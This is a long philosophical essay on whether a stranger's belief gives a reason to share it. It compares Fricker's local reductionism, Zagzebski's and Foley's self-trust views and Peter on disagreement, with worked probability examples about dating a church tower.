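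Fricker denies that respect for a speaker can be a reason to believe what they say. A reason to believe that a church's tower is older than its nave must bear on whether it is older. That the belief would be loyal, polite or respectful is at most a reason to try to bring oneself to hold it by indirect means. Fricker does not argue for this at length, and calls it a central issue in epistemology. Disagreement between speakers gives her view further support. If one stranger thinks the tower is older and another thinks the nave is, a listener owes them both respect but cannot believe them both. Respect does not help the listener choose between them, but learning that one of them has read the building accounts does.

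She can respect them in other ways. Fricker suggests listening carefully to what people say, being ready to rethink one's own view, and taking time to examine their credentials. The presumption of innocence similarly governs how a court treats a defendant, and a juror may have to acquit someone she thinks probably committed the crime.

Fricker thinks the best remaining case for universalism combines the two kinds of reason. People discover that other human beings have minds capable of knowledge, and respect then requires treating them as reliable until there is evidence that they are not. Fricker suggests that this may be Zagzebski's real view. Zagzebski could reject the description, because she defines a reason as whatever a conscientious person takes to indicate that a belief is true. On that definition, politeness would not be a reason to trust a stranger, since the conscientious person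 must take the stranger's belief as a sign of the truth. But Zagzebski then has to explain why the stranger's belief is such a sign, and the first route ran into difficulty on that question.

### Whether Zagzebski is still an egoist

Dobrzeniecki argues that Zagzebski's position is still a form of egoism, and he begins with a problem for universalism. Suppose a universalist decides for no reason to believe that the nave is older than the tower. She then meets a stranger who thinks the tower is older. Her own decision gives her no reason to hold her view, but the stranger's belief gives her some reason to hold his, so she should change her mind. Dobrzeniecki finds this odd, because adopting the view of the first person one meets seems as arbitrary as making up a view. He thinks the universalist ranks herself below other people, because she treats their beliefs, but not her own, as reasons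 to believe something.

The universalist has a good reply. A person's own belief gives her no extra reason to hold it, because she already has whatever reasons led her to it and should not count them twice. The stranger, however, may have reasons she lacks. If she had forgotten her own reasons, her old belief could also be evidence for her, as an old diary might be. In Dobrzeniecki's case, she knows she made up her view, whereas the stranger may have looked at the church. If she learned that he had made up his view too, this would defeat the evidence that his belief gave her.

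Zagzebski argues that I should trust other people when they show the conscientiousness that makes me trust myself. Dobrzeniecki's main objection is that I must first use my own faculties to recognise that they are conscientious, and he sees little difference between this and Fricker's advice to trust people only on good grounds. He adds that Zagzebski tells a person to follow her own careful reflection when it conflicts with the opinion of someone she regards as an authority.

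He calls her position moderate egoism and prefers it to universalism. He thinks it improves on Fricker's because it lets admiration count as a reason. He argues that someone who cannot follow the mathematics of general relativity also cannot check who is an expert on it, but she can still admire the intellectual virtues of a physicist such as Stephen Hawking. This is unfair to Fricker, who thinks that people can recognise experts by their training without being able to test the experts' knowledge.

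The charge of egoism is too broad if it rests only on Zagzebski's starting with her own faculties. Everyone must use their own faculties to notice that other people exist and have beliefs, so by that standard no one could be a universalist. An egoist requires evidence of another person's reliability before giving that person's belief any weight. Zagzebski seems to require such evidence when she asks for signs of conscientiousness, and there the charge is fair. It is less fair to her weaker claim that anyone's belief gives some reason to share it, because for that she needs to know only that the believer has faculties like hers.

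Yet even this claim depends on an inference that an egoist could make. If I am reliable because of my human faculties, and Anonymous has the same faculties, then I have evidence that he is reliable too. An egoist requires such evidence before she trusts anyone, so if the first route succeeded, she could trust Anonymous as much as a universalist would. The second route would leave a real difference between them, since it would require her to trust people without any evidence that they, or she, were reliable. But on that route, Fricker's traveller can refuse to cross another bridge.

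## Can one show that others are reliable without already trusting them?

An egoist can live an ordinary life only if she can find out which people are reliable, and Fricker's rule for deferring depends on this too. Some philosophers deny that hearers can generally get independent confirmation that a speaker is trustworthy. Since people plainly do learn from what others tell them, these philosophers conclude that hearers must have a right to trust speakers without such confirmation. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, accepts that people gain knowledge from what others tell them, as an egoist must unless she is willing to give up most of what she thinks she knows, but argues that the confirmation is often available.

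### Hume's induction and Coady's objection

Hume thought that experience confirms that others are reliable. In his view, we believe witnesses because we are used to finding that their reports agree with the facts, not because we can see before any experience that reports tend to be true. A woman asks the way to the station, follows the directions and gets there. She reads that a shop closes at six and finds the door locked at ten past. After thousands of such checks, she expects the next report to be true.

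Coady thinks that this account is hopeless. According to *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony* (O'Brien 2020), he objects that we have too little first-hand evidence, either about particular people or about types of speaker such as teachers and politicians. He also objects that Hume's appeal to "our observation" contains a "fatal ambiguity" about whose observation is meant. If Hume means the hearer's own, she has observed very little. If he means everyone's, there is plenty of evidence, but she knows about most of it only because other people have told her. Many apparent checks also rely on other people's word. For example, someone who checks her guidebook against an atlas is only comparing one report with another.

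*Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* argues that Coady is wrong to treat Hume as the founder of the view that each person must confirm reports by their own perception. But egoists need a reply to Coady regardless of what Hume meant.

She can first say that she has made more observations of her own than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people remember mistaken reports but hardly notice correct ones, because they expect reports to be correct. Someone who opens a tin labelled "tomatoes" and finds tomatoes has checked a report without thinking of it as a check.

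Shogenji, in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, answers the charge that the evidence for trusting testimony is either circular or scarce. According to the encyclopedia, he replies that a person can treat the general credibility of testimony as a hypothesis, which she confirms whenever she relies on a report and things turn out as it led her to expect. She need not keep count, because the confirmation is built into her growing skill at dealing with what people say. Circularity may also not be a special problem for testimony, according to the same encyclopedia. If a person cannot defend testimony by citing its past successes, then perhaps she cannot defend her eyesight by citing past successes of perception either.

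These replies show that a person can have a good deal of evidence that reports are mostly true, but not that this evidence covers every subject. Suppose she has checked 2,000 reports about directions, opening hours and the weather, and found 98 per cent of them right. If none of the reports was about a medieval building, that success rate is little evidence that people are right about church towers. Reports about the towers are also harder to check than directions, because she can't watch the masons at work.

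### One speaker and one statement

Fricker agrees with Coady that nobody can vindicate all testimony at once. *The Epistemology of Testimony* calls the demand for such a vindication global reductionism. On this view, a belief based on testimony is justified only if the believer can offer sufficient grounds for it that do not come from testimony. Fricker defends a local version, which concerns only whether a hearer can sometimes get enough independent evidence that a particular speaker is trustworthy about what he is now saying. This evidence must not depend on assuming that he is trustworthy, but it may include what other people have told her.

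She argues that the general claim "testimony is reliable" is neither enough to justify belief in a particular statement nor necessary for it. Even if most people are right most of the time, a particular speaker may be drunk or upset, and someone who is usually accurate may be a poor witness to a quarrel in which she was involved. The general claim isn't necessary because a man who is notoriously wrong about many things can still be trusted about what he had for breakfast.

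For Fricker, a speaker is trustworthy about a statement if he makes it sincerely and is competent on the point, meaning that if he were sincerely to assert it, it would be true. Competence in this sense requires more than making a true statement. Suppose the reader already knows that the tower is older than the nave, and a stranger then says so. She knows he is right, but he may have tossed a coin, so she has learned nothing about his competence. To show that he is trustworthy about the tower, she needs evidence about him, such as that he has read the building accounts. But his being right this time can count towards his record, and a longer record would give her some reason to believe what he says next.

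Fricker, however, thinks that working out why a speaker said something gives a hearer better evidence than the speaker's track record does. If a reliable friend claims to have seen a flying saucer, the hearer will wonder whether he is joking, has gone mad, has been tricked or is telling the truth, and what she believes will depend on which explanation is best. This partly answers Coady's complaint, because a hearer can explain a stranger's remark without knowing his track record. When a New Yorker tells a visitor which train goes to Harlem, the best explanation is usually that he knows and wants to help.

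This method is less helpful with Anonymous. He may believe the tower is older because he has read the accounts, because a guide told him or because it looked old to him. Nothing in his list favours one explanation over the others. Even with the New Yorker, the visitor relies on general knowledge of what local people know and want, and she learned some of this from other people.

### A doctor's credentials

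Fricker's example of justified trust is trusting a doctor who she knows went to an excellent medical school. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a mole is harmless. The patient might defend her trust as follows.

| What she needs to be true | Her grounds | Whose word she takes |
|---|---|---|
| The woman in the room is the doctor named on the door | The receptionist sent her there | The receptionist's |
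| That doctor graduated from the school | A certificate on the wall | The school's |
| The school is excellent | A newspaper ranking | The journalists' |
| Its graduates can recognise a dangerous mole | They passed its examinations | The examiners' |
| What it teaches about moles is correct | Published research | The researchers' |
| The doctor examined the mole carefully | The patient watched her do it | Nobody's |

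The patient has seen only one of the six things for herself and takes the other five on trust. If each of those five had a 95 per cent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all were true would be 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. A chain of reports can therefore be less reliable than any single report in it. The 77 per cent figure would understate the case for believing the doctor, though, because she may be right about the mole even if the newspaper overrated her school.

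To investigate further, the patient might look the doctor up in an official register, but then she is relying on the register. If she asks a second doctor about the mole, she can raise the same questions about him. *The Epistemology of Testimony* notes that the global reductionist faces an obvious problem if the further grounds are themselves testimony. The patient could try to end the regress with something she has observed, for instance that the doctor once said a rash would clear up within a week and it did. But many rashes clear up within a week anyway, and being right about a rash is weak evidence that the doctor is right about a mole.

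She can also argue that institutions make errors and fraud less likely. Researchers want to protect their reputations and know that others may try to repeat their work. According to an overview quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, serious fraud in science is probably rare, but there are no reliable data on how common it is. In any case, most patients know about these safeguards only from what they have read or heard.

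The patient's trust is still reasonable by Fricker's local standard, because she has evidence about the doctor besides the doctor's own word. But the example shows that an egoist cannot correctly claim to have checked everyone she relies on. The patient's evidence is her own in that she has it, but other people supplied most of it. A defensible egoism has to let her use what she has already learned from others, provided that she was justified in believing it, and then explain how she came to be justified.

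### What childhood trust concedes

Everyone begins by trusting people whose reliability they have not checked. Fricker describes a stage of "simple trust", in which a child believes whatever a speaker tells her and cannot conceive that it might be false. Children learn their language and form their first picture of the world in this way. This is a large part of why Fricker considers global reductionism hopeless.

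A universalist can turn this admission into a dilemma. An adult judges speakers partly by using beliefs she acquired as a simple truster. If those beliefs were justified when she acquired them, another person's word can justify a belief without evidence that the person is reliable. If they were not justified then, it is hard to see how they can now help justify her trust in a doctor.

Fricker replies as a coherentist, someone who holds that a belief's justification depends on how well it fits with the believer's other beliefs. In her view, whether people should trust a speaker depends on whether ordinary reasoning from their current beliefs supports it, not on how they came to have those beliefs. She does not think people can or should set aside everything they have learned from others and try to rebuild it from what remains. A girl was naive to believe her boastful uncle when he told her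 that nettles sting, but once a nettle has stung her, her belief no longer depends on him.

Few of the beliefs people adopt in childhood are as easy to test as that one. Someone who has never been to Australia believes it exists because maps, news reports and acquaintances all agree that it does. So Fricker's reply works only if agreement among reports can justify a belief without each report first deserving some trust.

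Agreement can sometimes show that people are reliable without our already trusting them. Suppose a tower was built in one of ten decades, each equally likely, and two strangers both say the 1340s. The reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that both are always right and a 90 per cent chance that both are always wrong, each picking one of the nine wrong decades at random. One stranger's answer alone would leave the 1340s at 10 per cent. But if both are always wrong, they will name the same decade only one time in nine. The chance that they agree and are right is 10 per cent, and the chance that they agree and are wrong is 90 ÷ 9, which is also 10 per cent. Once they have agreed, the 1340s are 50 per cent likely.

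An egoist could accept this result, since the agreement is itself evidence that the strangers are reliable. But the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the strangers are either both reliable or both unreliable. If each instead had a separate 10 per cent chance of being reliable, their agreement would leave the probability of the 1340s at 10 per cent. The second is that they would not make the same mistake, which is false if both read the same faulty guidebook. To know whether these assumptions hold, the reader needs information about the strangers, and she may have to get some of it from other people.

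In her later paper on self-trust, Fricker herself describes another problem with relying on coherence. A child who learns to regard certain people as unquestionable authorities will tend to reject any later evidence against them. Her beliefs may then fit together very well because she has thrown out whatever did not fit.

Fricker could instead excuse childhood trust in the way she excuses self-trust. A small child cannot avoid relying on her parents, so she does nothing wrong by relying on them, whereas an adult can usually suspend judgement about what a stranger tells her. This position is consistent, but an egoist who takes it can no longer say that trust must always wait for evidence of reliability, only that it must wait once a person is able to ask for evidence. This removes one objection to universalism, that trusting people before checking them is always irrational, but it does not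 establish universalism about Anonymous, since an adult reader can ask for evidence.

### How trusting young children are

Young children may be less gullible than Fricker's description suggests. In a 2011 overview cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists Paul Harris and Kathleen Corriveau conclude that young children keep track of how reliable their informants have been. Children also attend to an informant's "cultural standing", roughly whether the person is typical of the child's own culture. The encyclopedia presents this selectiveness as a reason to doubt Reid's picture of children as highly credulous.

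The findings support the egoist a little, because they suggest that the period of wholly uncritical trust is short. But a child can track someone's accuracy only if she already has something to compare that person's statements with. Suppose one adult calls a ball a "ball" and another calls it a "shoe". A child who prefers to learn new words from the first adult is tracking reliability, but she knows which adult is right only because she earlier trusted someone else who taught her the word "ball".

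Attention to cultural standing is less obviously a guide to truth. Harris and Corriveau say that the two habits together favour information that is "either true or culturally typical". If everyone in a village has the wrong date for the church, a child who prefers typical villagers will learn the wrong date. Psychological findings about how children choose their informants can show whether egoism requires something that people find unnatural, but not whether a stranger's belief is a good reason to share it.

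### Whether hearers can tell who is lying

Fricker thinks that adults should assess every speaker. This requires only that a hearer stay alert enough to notice and respond to any signs of dishonesty or incompetence. She need not vet a passer-by before believing him about the time. Much of this monitoring is unconscious. The hearer may be unable to say what put her off a speaker, as long as she can truthfully say that she can tell about that kind of thing. Fricker thinks that hearers often can tell when someone is insincere, because few people are expert at hiding it.

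Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) argues that psychological research on detecting deception contradicts this. He concludes that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly, and no better at making beliefs "sensitive", meaning that the hearer would not hold the belief if it were false.

Monitoring speakers for signs of lying can achieve little. Suppose that 90 of 100 statements are honest and true, and the other 10 are lies. If a hearer believes all of them, 90 per cent of what he believes is true. Another hearer monitors the speakers and rejects half of the lies, but she often mistakes honest speakers' nervousness for a sign of lying, so she also rejects 40 per cent of the honest statements. She believes 54 truths and 5 lies, so about 92 per cent of what she believes is true, but she has missed 36 truths in order to avoid five false beliefs.

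If Michaelian is right, a hearer often cannot truthfully say that she can tell when people are lying, and so loses the defence that Fricker offers her. But Fricker also treats sincerity as the default, which a hearer may assume unless she notices signs of deceit. She bases this default on the claim that nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere. That could be true because most people are honest, even if liars look no different from anyone else. But poor lie detection also makes it harder to know how honest people are, because a hearer who discovers only three of every ten lies will think that lying is less common than it is.

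The research is about sincerity, so it does not help settle the dispute about Anonymous, whose list contains his real beliefs. Any mistakes in it are honest, and Fricker agrees that honest mistakes seldom show in a speaker's manner. The reader therefore could not use even a perfect lie detector to find out whether Anonymous knows anything about towers.

### Trusting first and checking first

Fricker's demand that hearers monitor speakers faces a further difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes partly from Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson. If monitoring means only that a hearer would notice signs of untrustworthiness, then people who trust by default can do it too, and her view hardly differs from theirs. If monitoring requires a special effort, she is asking for more than people can manage in ordinary conversation.

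This dilemma applies best to the everyday topics on which Fricker already assumes competence, such as a speaker's name or what is on the table in front of him. On harder topics, she says a hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's talents and circumstances to be justified in believing him. Someone who trusts by default does not need that knowledge, so the two views still differ about the tower.

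The two policies can be compared by what happens to people who follow them. The encyclopedia cites work on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains in any one round by cheating, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. In simulated contests, a strategy called "tit-for-tat" scored better overall than its rivals. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, which resembles trusting people until they prove untrustworthy. But the result depends on the players meeting repeatedly and being able to tell when the other has cheated. A listener may meet a stranger only once, and she may never discover that what he told her about the tower was wrong. The game also covers only the incentive to cheat, not honest mistakes.

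The value of checking also depends on how many reports a person can check. Suppose she hears 100 reports and has time to check only 20. As before, she scores 1 point for a true belief, loses 3 for a false one and scores 0 for suspending judgement. If 95 per cent of the reports are true, she scores 95 − 15 = 80 by believing them all and 19 by believing only those that pass a check. If 65 per cent are true, she scores 65 − 105 = −40 by believing them all and 13 by believing only those that pass. On these assumptions, default trust does better whenever more than about 79 per cent of the reports are true.

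She could also use her 20 checks to decide how far to trust the other 80 reports. On the topic where 95 per cent are true, she would typically find 19 of the 20 correct and believe the other 80, for a total of 19 + 76 − 12 = 83. On the topic where 65 per cent are true, she would find about 13 correct, suspend judgement on the other 80 and keep her 13 points. This policy does at least as well as either of the others in both cases, and it is close to what Hume and Fricker recommend. But it requires her to check 20 reports on each topic. She can check directions to the station on foot, but to check the dates of medieval towers she would need the building accounts, and she would have to trust the clerks who wrote them.

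## How much an unknown person's belief counts, alone and amid disagreement

A listener often has no documents to check a stranger's opinion against and no record of his earlier opinions. She can still work out how much his opinion would count if people like him were right a given proportion of the time. Egoists and universalists who do this sometimes reach very different figures and sometimes nearly the same one.

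### One stranger and a yes-or-no question

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A claim that is 1 per cent likely has odds of 1 to 99, and one that is 50 per cent likely has even odds. When the listener learns what someone believes, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio of his belief.

On a yes-or-no question, the ratio depends on the stranger's reliability, the chance that he is right. If he is right 60 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct, he has a 60 per cent chance of believing the claim if it is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. The ratio is then 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. For a reliability of *r*, the ratio is *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). If he is right half the time, the ratio is 1 and his opinion leaves her odds unchanged.

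The listener seldom knows how reliable a stranger is, but to weigh a single opinion she needs only his expected reliability, the probability-weighted average of the possibilities. Suppose there is a one in four chance that he is right 90 per cent of the time, and that otherwise he is guessing and is right half the time. His expected reliability is (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.6, so his opinion should move her as much as that of someone she knows to be right 60 per cent of the time.

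An egoist who leaves her odds unchanged acts as if a stranger's expected reliability were 0.5. A modest universalist puts it higher, for example at 0.6. If the listener initially thinks a claim is 1 per cent likely, she should respond to strangers' opinions as follows.

| What she learns | Combined ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| One stranger with an expected reliability of 0.5 believes it | 1 | 1% |
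| One stranger with an expected reliability of 0.6 believes it | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Five independent strangers at 0.6 believe it | 7.6 | 7.1% |
| Five strangers at 0.6 believe it, all copying one source | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Twelve independent strangers at 0.6 believe it | 130 | 57% |
| Five independent strangers at 0.6 believe it and five disbelieve it | 1 | 1% |

Charity Anderson objects that a weak reason will seldom change what anyone believes. This is true of a single stranger's belief, which raises the claim's probability by only half a percentage point. But twelve independent strangers would make the claim more likely than not, even though the listener has not checked any of them.

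Full-weight universalism requires a much higher expected reliability. If outright belief requires a probability of 90 per cent, one stranger's word is enough to justify believing a claim that started at even odds only if the stranger's expected reliability is at least 0.9. For a claim that started at 1 per cent, it would have to be about 0.999. A full-weight universalist can reply that such a low starting probability is itself a defeater, but then her default covers only claims that were already fairly plausible.

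### Copying, and the risk of it

The figure of 7.1 per cent depends on the five strangers being independent, meaning that if the listener knew whether the claim was true, learning what one of them believed would tell her nothing more about what the others believed. If four of them just repeat the first, they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong, so their beliefs give her no further evidence.

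A listener often does not know whether people copied each other. Averaging the results for independence and copying gives too high a figure. Suppose the five are equally likely to be independent or to have all copied one source. If the claim is true, the chance that all five believe it is half of 0.6 plus half of 0.6⁵, or about 0.339. If it is false, the chance is half of 0.4 plus half of 0.4⁵, or about 0.205. The ratio is about 1.65, which raises the claim's probability from 1 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Even a one in ten chance of copying reduces the result to 2.6 per cent, from 7.1 per cent when the five are certainly independent.

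The effect is so large because copiers always agree, while five independent people who are each right only 60 per cent of the time seldom all do. So if five people agree, that is evidence that they copied. This is a serious problem for the common consent argument for God's existence, which relies on the number of believers, because nobody can fully trace where they got their belief.

When a large group of independent strangers splits almost evenly over a claim, the listener should lower her estimate of their reliability and hardly change her view of the claim. If 205 such people were each right 60 per cent of the time, about 123 of them would usually be on the same side, so a nearly even split suggests that they are doing little better than guessing. It is a mistake to keep their reliability fixed at 0.6, because then only the difference between the numbers on each side would matter. With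 that reliability, 105 believers and 100 disbelievers would raise the claim's probability to 7.1 per cent, just as five believers with no opponents would, which is hard to accept.

### Agreement among people who earn no credit alone

Five independent strangers with an expected reliability of 0.5 each contribute a ratio of 1. The product of these ratios is also 1, so their agreement adds nothing, however many such people agree.

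Some coherentists hoped that agreement could make reports credible even if no single report deserved any credit. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson both argued that independent reports can't raise the probability of a claim together if none of them would raise it alone. Agreement can only amplify credibility that the individual reports already have. On these assumptions, an egoist who gives each stranger no credit must also give none to a crowd of strangers who agree.

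Huemer later pointed out that the result depends on how one defines independence. The listener may be unsure how reliable the witnesses are, and their reliability may vary together. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann use models of this general kind. In their models, a witness is either reliable or answers as if at random, and the listener learns how reliable the witnesses are from how well their reports fit together.

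Suppose there is a one in five chance that a whole group is always right. Otherwise, each member is right only three times in eight, independently of the rest. A single member's expected reliability is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.375) = 0.5, so his opinion alone changes nothing. But five members are about 2.7 times as likely to agree that a claim is true if it is true than if it is false, so their agreement raises a claim's probability from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent. This is because agreement makes it more likely that the group is the kind that is always right. Agreement between only two members has no effect, because the two kinds of group happen to balance exactly. As with the two strangers who both named the 1340s, the calculation assumes that the members' reliability varies together and that they do not share mistakes.

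Agreement also doesn't show whether people are usually right or usually wrong. If two people answer yes-or-no questions independently and are each right 90 per cent of the time, they will agree on 82 per cent of the questions, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two people who are each right 10 per cent of the time will agree just as often. Someone who compared their answers without knowing the correct ones could not tell which pair was which. She would have to either check a few answers, as egoists would ask, or presume that people are right more often than wrong, as universalists would allow.

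### Why "I know nothing about him" is not neutral

An egoist might say that Anonymous has a 50 per cent chance of being right, because she knows nothing about his reliability. On a yes-or-no question, this leaves her opinion unchanged. But suppose she thinks the tower is equally likely to have been built in any of ten decades, and Anonymous believes it was built in the 1340s. Giving him a 50 per cent chance of being right raises her probability for the 1340s from 10 to 50 per cent.

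The likelihood ratio gives the same result. If the tower dates from the 1340s, his chance of believing that it does is 50 per cent. If it dates from another decade, and his mistakes are equally likely to fall on any of the nine wrong answers, his chance of believing that it dates from the 1340s is 0.5 ÷ 9, or about 5.6 per cent. The ratio of these chances is 9, and multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by it gives even odds.

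She could also ask whether the tower was built in the 1340s, yes or no. If she treats him as fifty-fifty on that question, his opinion leaves her probability for the 1340s at 10 per cent. His belief is the same in both cases, so she can't accept both results. She can't work out from her ignorance of his reliability which question to treat him as fifty-fifty on.

To leave the 1340s at 10 per cent, she has to set his expected reliability at 10 per cent, the same as a random choice. This is a strong assumption. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that he knows the decade. His expected reliability is then 10 per cent only if he is always wrong when he does not know. If he chooses at random in those cases, it is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19, and the 1340s rise to 19 per cent. So on questions with many possible answers, even a small chance that a stranger knows the answer supports modest universalism.

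This calculation assumes that Anonymous's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong decades. Suppose instead that a faulty guidebook gives the 1340s, and that when the tower was built in another decade, half of the people who get the date wrong follow the guidebook. Anonymous is still right half the time, but he now has a 25 per cent chance of naming the 1340s when the tower was built in another decade. The ratio falls from 9 to 2, and the probability that the tower was built in the 1340s rises only to 18 per cent. A listener should therefore consider which mistakes people tend to make, as well as how often they make them.

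The egoist has a better reply, which is to refuse to give a single figure for a stranger's reliability. She might say that, for all she knows, it is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 on a yes-or-no question. The ratio is then between 0.43 and 4, and a claim that started at 1 per cent could end up between 0.4 and 3.9 per cent. This range gives her no reason to become more confident rather than less, which is close to what egoists claim. But it also gives her no reason to stay at exactly 1 per cent, and she may have to choose a figure when she acts.

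### Where an estimate of reliability can come from

The formula requires an estimate of the believer's expected reliability, which has to come from elsewhere. Fricker would look for evidence of the believer's training, experience or position. Huemer's egoist can use what she has observed about people in general, so she may begin with an estimate above 0.5 on topics where she has often seen them get things right.

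By Foley's reasoning, if the reader trusts her own first impressions of old buildings to be right 60 per cent of the time and has no reason to think Anonymous is different, she can use 0.6 for him too. This works only if she is entitled to that figure. General self-trust does not give her a figure for medieval towers, and if she gets one by checking her past impressions, she has the kind of evidence an egoist wants.

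Burge's argument does not provide a figure for how much an unknown person's belief counts either, because the entitlement he defends, to believe what people say, holds even in a town of liars. Zagzebski would give a higher figure to someone whom the listener sees taking care.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule by which someone who has been right *s* times out of *n* has an expected reliability of (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). With no record, this is 1 ÷ 2, which suits an egoist on yes-or-no questions because it is no better than chance. A universalist could instead start at 0.6, as if she had already seen a stranger be right three times out of five, and add the real record to that count.

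After ten checks, six of them successful, the egoist's estimate is 7 ÷ 12, or 58 per cent, and the universalist's is 9 ÷ 15, or 60 per cent. After 100 checks, 90 of them successful, both estimates are about 89 per cent. The two starting points therefore matter mainly when the listener has little evidence about the person, as with Anonymous. Laplace's rule is no more neutral than the egoist's fifty-fifty, because it also starts at one half, which would raise the probability of one decade out of ten to 50 per cent.

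### Strangers who contradict each other

Foley says that when two unknown people disagree, their opinions tend to cancel out. The formula gives the same result on a yes-or-no question. If both people have an expected reliability of 0.6, one opinion multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the other divides them by 1.5.

Conflicting opinions about the decade do not cancel out so completely. Suppose Anonymous thinks the tower was built in the 1340s and another unknown person thinks it was built in the 1350s. If each is right half the time, independently of the other, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other decades, each of the two decades is 35 per cent likely. The reader still can't choose between them, but the chance that the tower was built in one of them has risen from 20 to 69 per cent, so the two opinions are informative even though they disagree.

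With more disagreement, even this disappears. *You Can't Trust a Philosopher* opens with an epigraph from Descartes, who remarks that learned people hold many conflicting opinions on the same matter, though at most one can be true. If ten scholars each name a different one of the ten decades, exactly one is right, so their average reliability is 10 per cent, which is no better than chance. Their opinions give the reader no more reason to favour one decade than she had before.

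An egoist can use this evidence as well as a universalist. *You Can't Trust a Philosopher* starts from the classical view that each person must build all her knowledge on evidence to which she has privileged access, but it allows that she can infer from this evidence that others disagree with her. An egoist can see that nine of the ten scholars are wrong without trusting any of them.

### When a stranger contradicts the listener

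Suppose the reader has looked at the masonry and thinks it 80 per cent likely that the nave is older. She then learns that Anonymous believes the tower is older. If his expected reliability is 0.6, her odds fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 1.5, and her confidence from 80 to 73 per cent. Under Foley's priority thesis, by contrast, her own opinion defeats the reason his would have given her. She may stay at 80 per cent unless she has a special reason to think he is better placed to judge.

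Foley's rule follows from his account of why strangers deserve any trust. *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy* quotes the phrase "self-trust radiates outward", meaning from a person's current self to other people and to her past and future selves. If she trusts Anonymous only because she trusts herself, it seems odd to let him override one of the opinions she trusts.

But her trust in him rests on her faculties in general, and one disagreement does little to make their faculties less alike. *Defeasibility, Trust, and the Priority Thesis* (2006), a discussion of Foley's book, notes his remark that the pressure to give others credit is "extremely difficult" to avoid. It is surprising that a pressure so hard to avoid should disappear as soon as the other person disagrees.

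The rule may also make her conclusion depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose she reads Anonymous's list first, while she has no opinion. His belief makes her 60 per cent confident that the tower is older. She then looks at the masonry, which favours the nave by 4 to 1, and becomes 73 per cent confident that the nave is older. If she had looked at the masonry first, it would have made her 80 per cent confident that the nave is older, and the list would not have changed that. Foley can avoid this by saying that once her own opinion goes against Anonymous, his belief stops counting even if she learned of it earlier. She would then reach 80 per cent in both cases, but only by discarding evidence that she had reasonably used before.

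The rule is harder to accept when more people disagree with her. If twelve independent people, each with a reliability of 0.6, all do so, the formula reduces her confidence in the nave from 80 to about 3 per cent. Foley could count their unanimity as a special reason to think she is mistaken. That seems right, but each of the twelve must then contribute something to that reason, and it is hard to see why a person who contributes something in a group would contribute nothing alone.

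The priority thesis makes better sense as a rule about outright belief. Someone who believes the nave is older need not abandon her belief each time she finds an unknown person who disagrees. At 73 per cent confidence, she is still much closer to her original view than to his, because his opinion is weak evidence compared with hers. His opinion still has some weight despite the conflict.

### Whether to favour oneself

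Zagzebski rejects the idea that a person may favour her own opinion because it is hers. She says that any reason a person has for trusting one of her own beliefs is, other things being equal, just as much a reason for trusting someone else's. When a person disagrees with someone she admires, the disagreement threatens the reasonableness of her belief. The threat is smaller if others she admires just as much agree with her, but Zagzebski does not think it disappears.

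Equal treatment would still allow the reader to give her own opinion more weight than Anonymous's, because she knows that she looked at the masonry and does not know whether he has ever seen the church. Zagzebski can therefore accept a ratio of 4 for the reader's observation and 1.5 for Anonymous's belief, but she can't accept a ratio of exactly 1 for his belief just because it conflicts with the reader's.

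When Anonymous disagrees with her, she has reason to trust him less, as Enoch argued, but she also has reason to trust her own opinion less. Suppose again that there is a one in four chance that he is right 90 per cent of the time, and that otherwise he is guessing. If she is 80 per cent confident that the nave is older and he disagrees, the chance that he is a good judge falls from 25 to about 15 per cent, and her confidence falls to 73 per cent.

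Lee cites a similar point by the philosopher David Christensen about friends who had already found each other equally reliable. The calculation about Anonymous does not need that assumption.

Karl Schafer gives another argument for favouring oneself. In his example, a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and each answer has a 95 per cent chance of being right. She then receives a second list of answers, which agrees with hers on 95 questions. Schafer concludes that she should think the second list less reliable than her own, since its agreement with hers is the only evidence she has about it.

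Fabienne Peter, who also criticised Enoch, replies that the second list might be completely right. If the person's own list is 95 per cent reliable, she should expect about five mistakes in it, and those could be on the five questions where the lists disagree. The expected number of disagreements supports Peter's reply. If both lists were 95 per cent reliable and made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 9.5 questions on average. If the second list were 90 per cent reliable, it would disagree with hers on about 14. So five disagreements suggest that the second list is better than hers, unless the two lists share mistakes, perhaps because their compilers used the same book.

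Peter also argues that people may rely on their own faculties because they cannot avoid it, but that this does not entitle them to believe their faculties are reliable, let alone more reliable than someone else's. She thinks practical reasons can justify self-trust when there is no evidence against it. For instance, people cannot act rationally without forming beliefs about their situation. But those reasons do not outweigh evidence that a person has trusted herself too much.

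She gives the example of a hiring panelist who learns that a colleague's first choice is the candidate she ranked last. If the panelist has no good reason to think herself the better judge, she should ask whether her own ranking went wrong. On this view, a person may rely on herself before checking, but a disagreement can give her a reason to check.

### Who counts as a peer

Philosophers usually discuss disagreement between epistemic peers, such as Ruth and Solomon in the chocolate mousse example. Whether Anonymous could be a peer depends on how one defines the term. Peter counts someone as a peer if they have the same evidence as oneself and one expects them to be equally reliable. She says this expectation does not require good evidence that they are. It may be enough to have no good reason to think oneself more reliable. On that definition, an unknown person with the same evidence could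 be a peer before anyone had checked their record.

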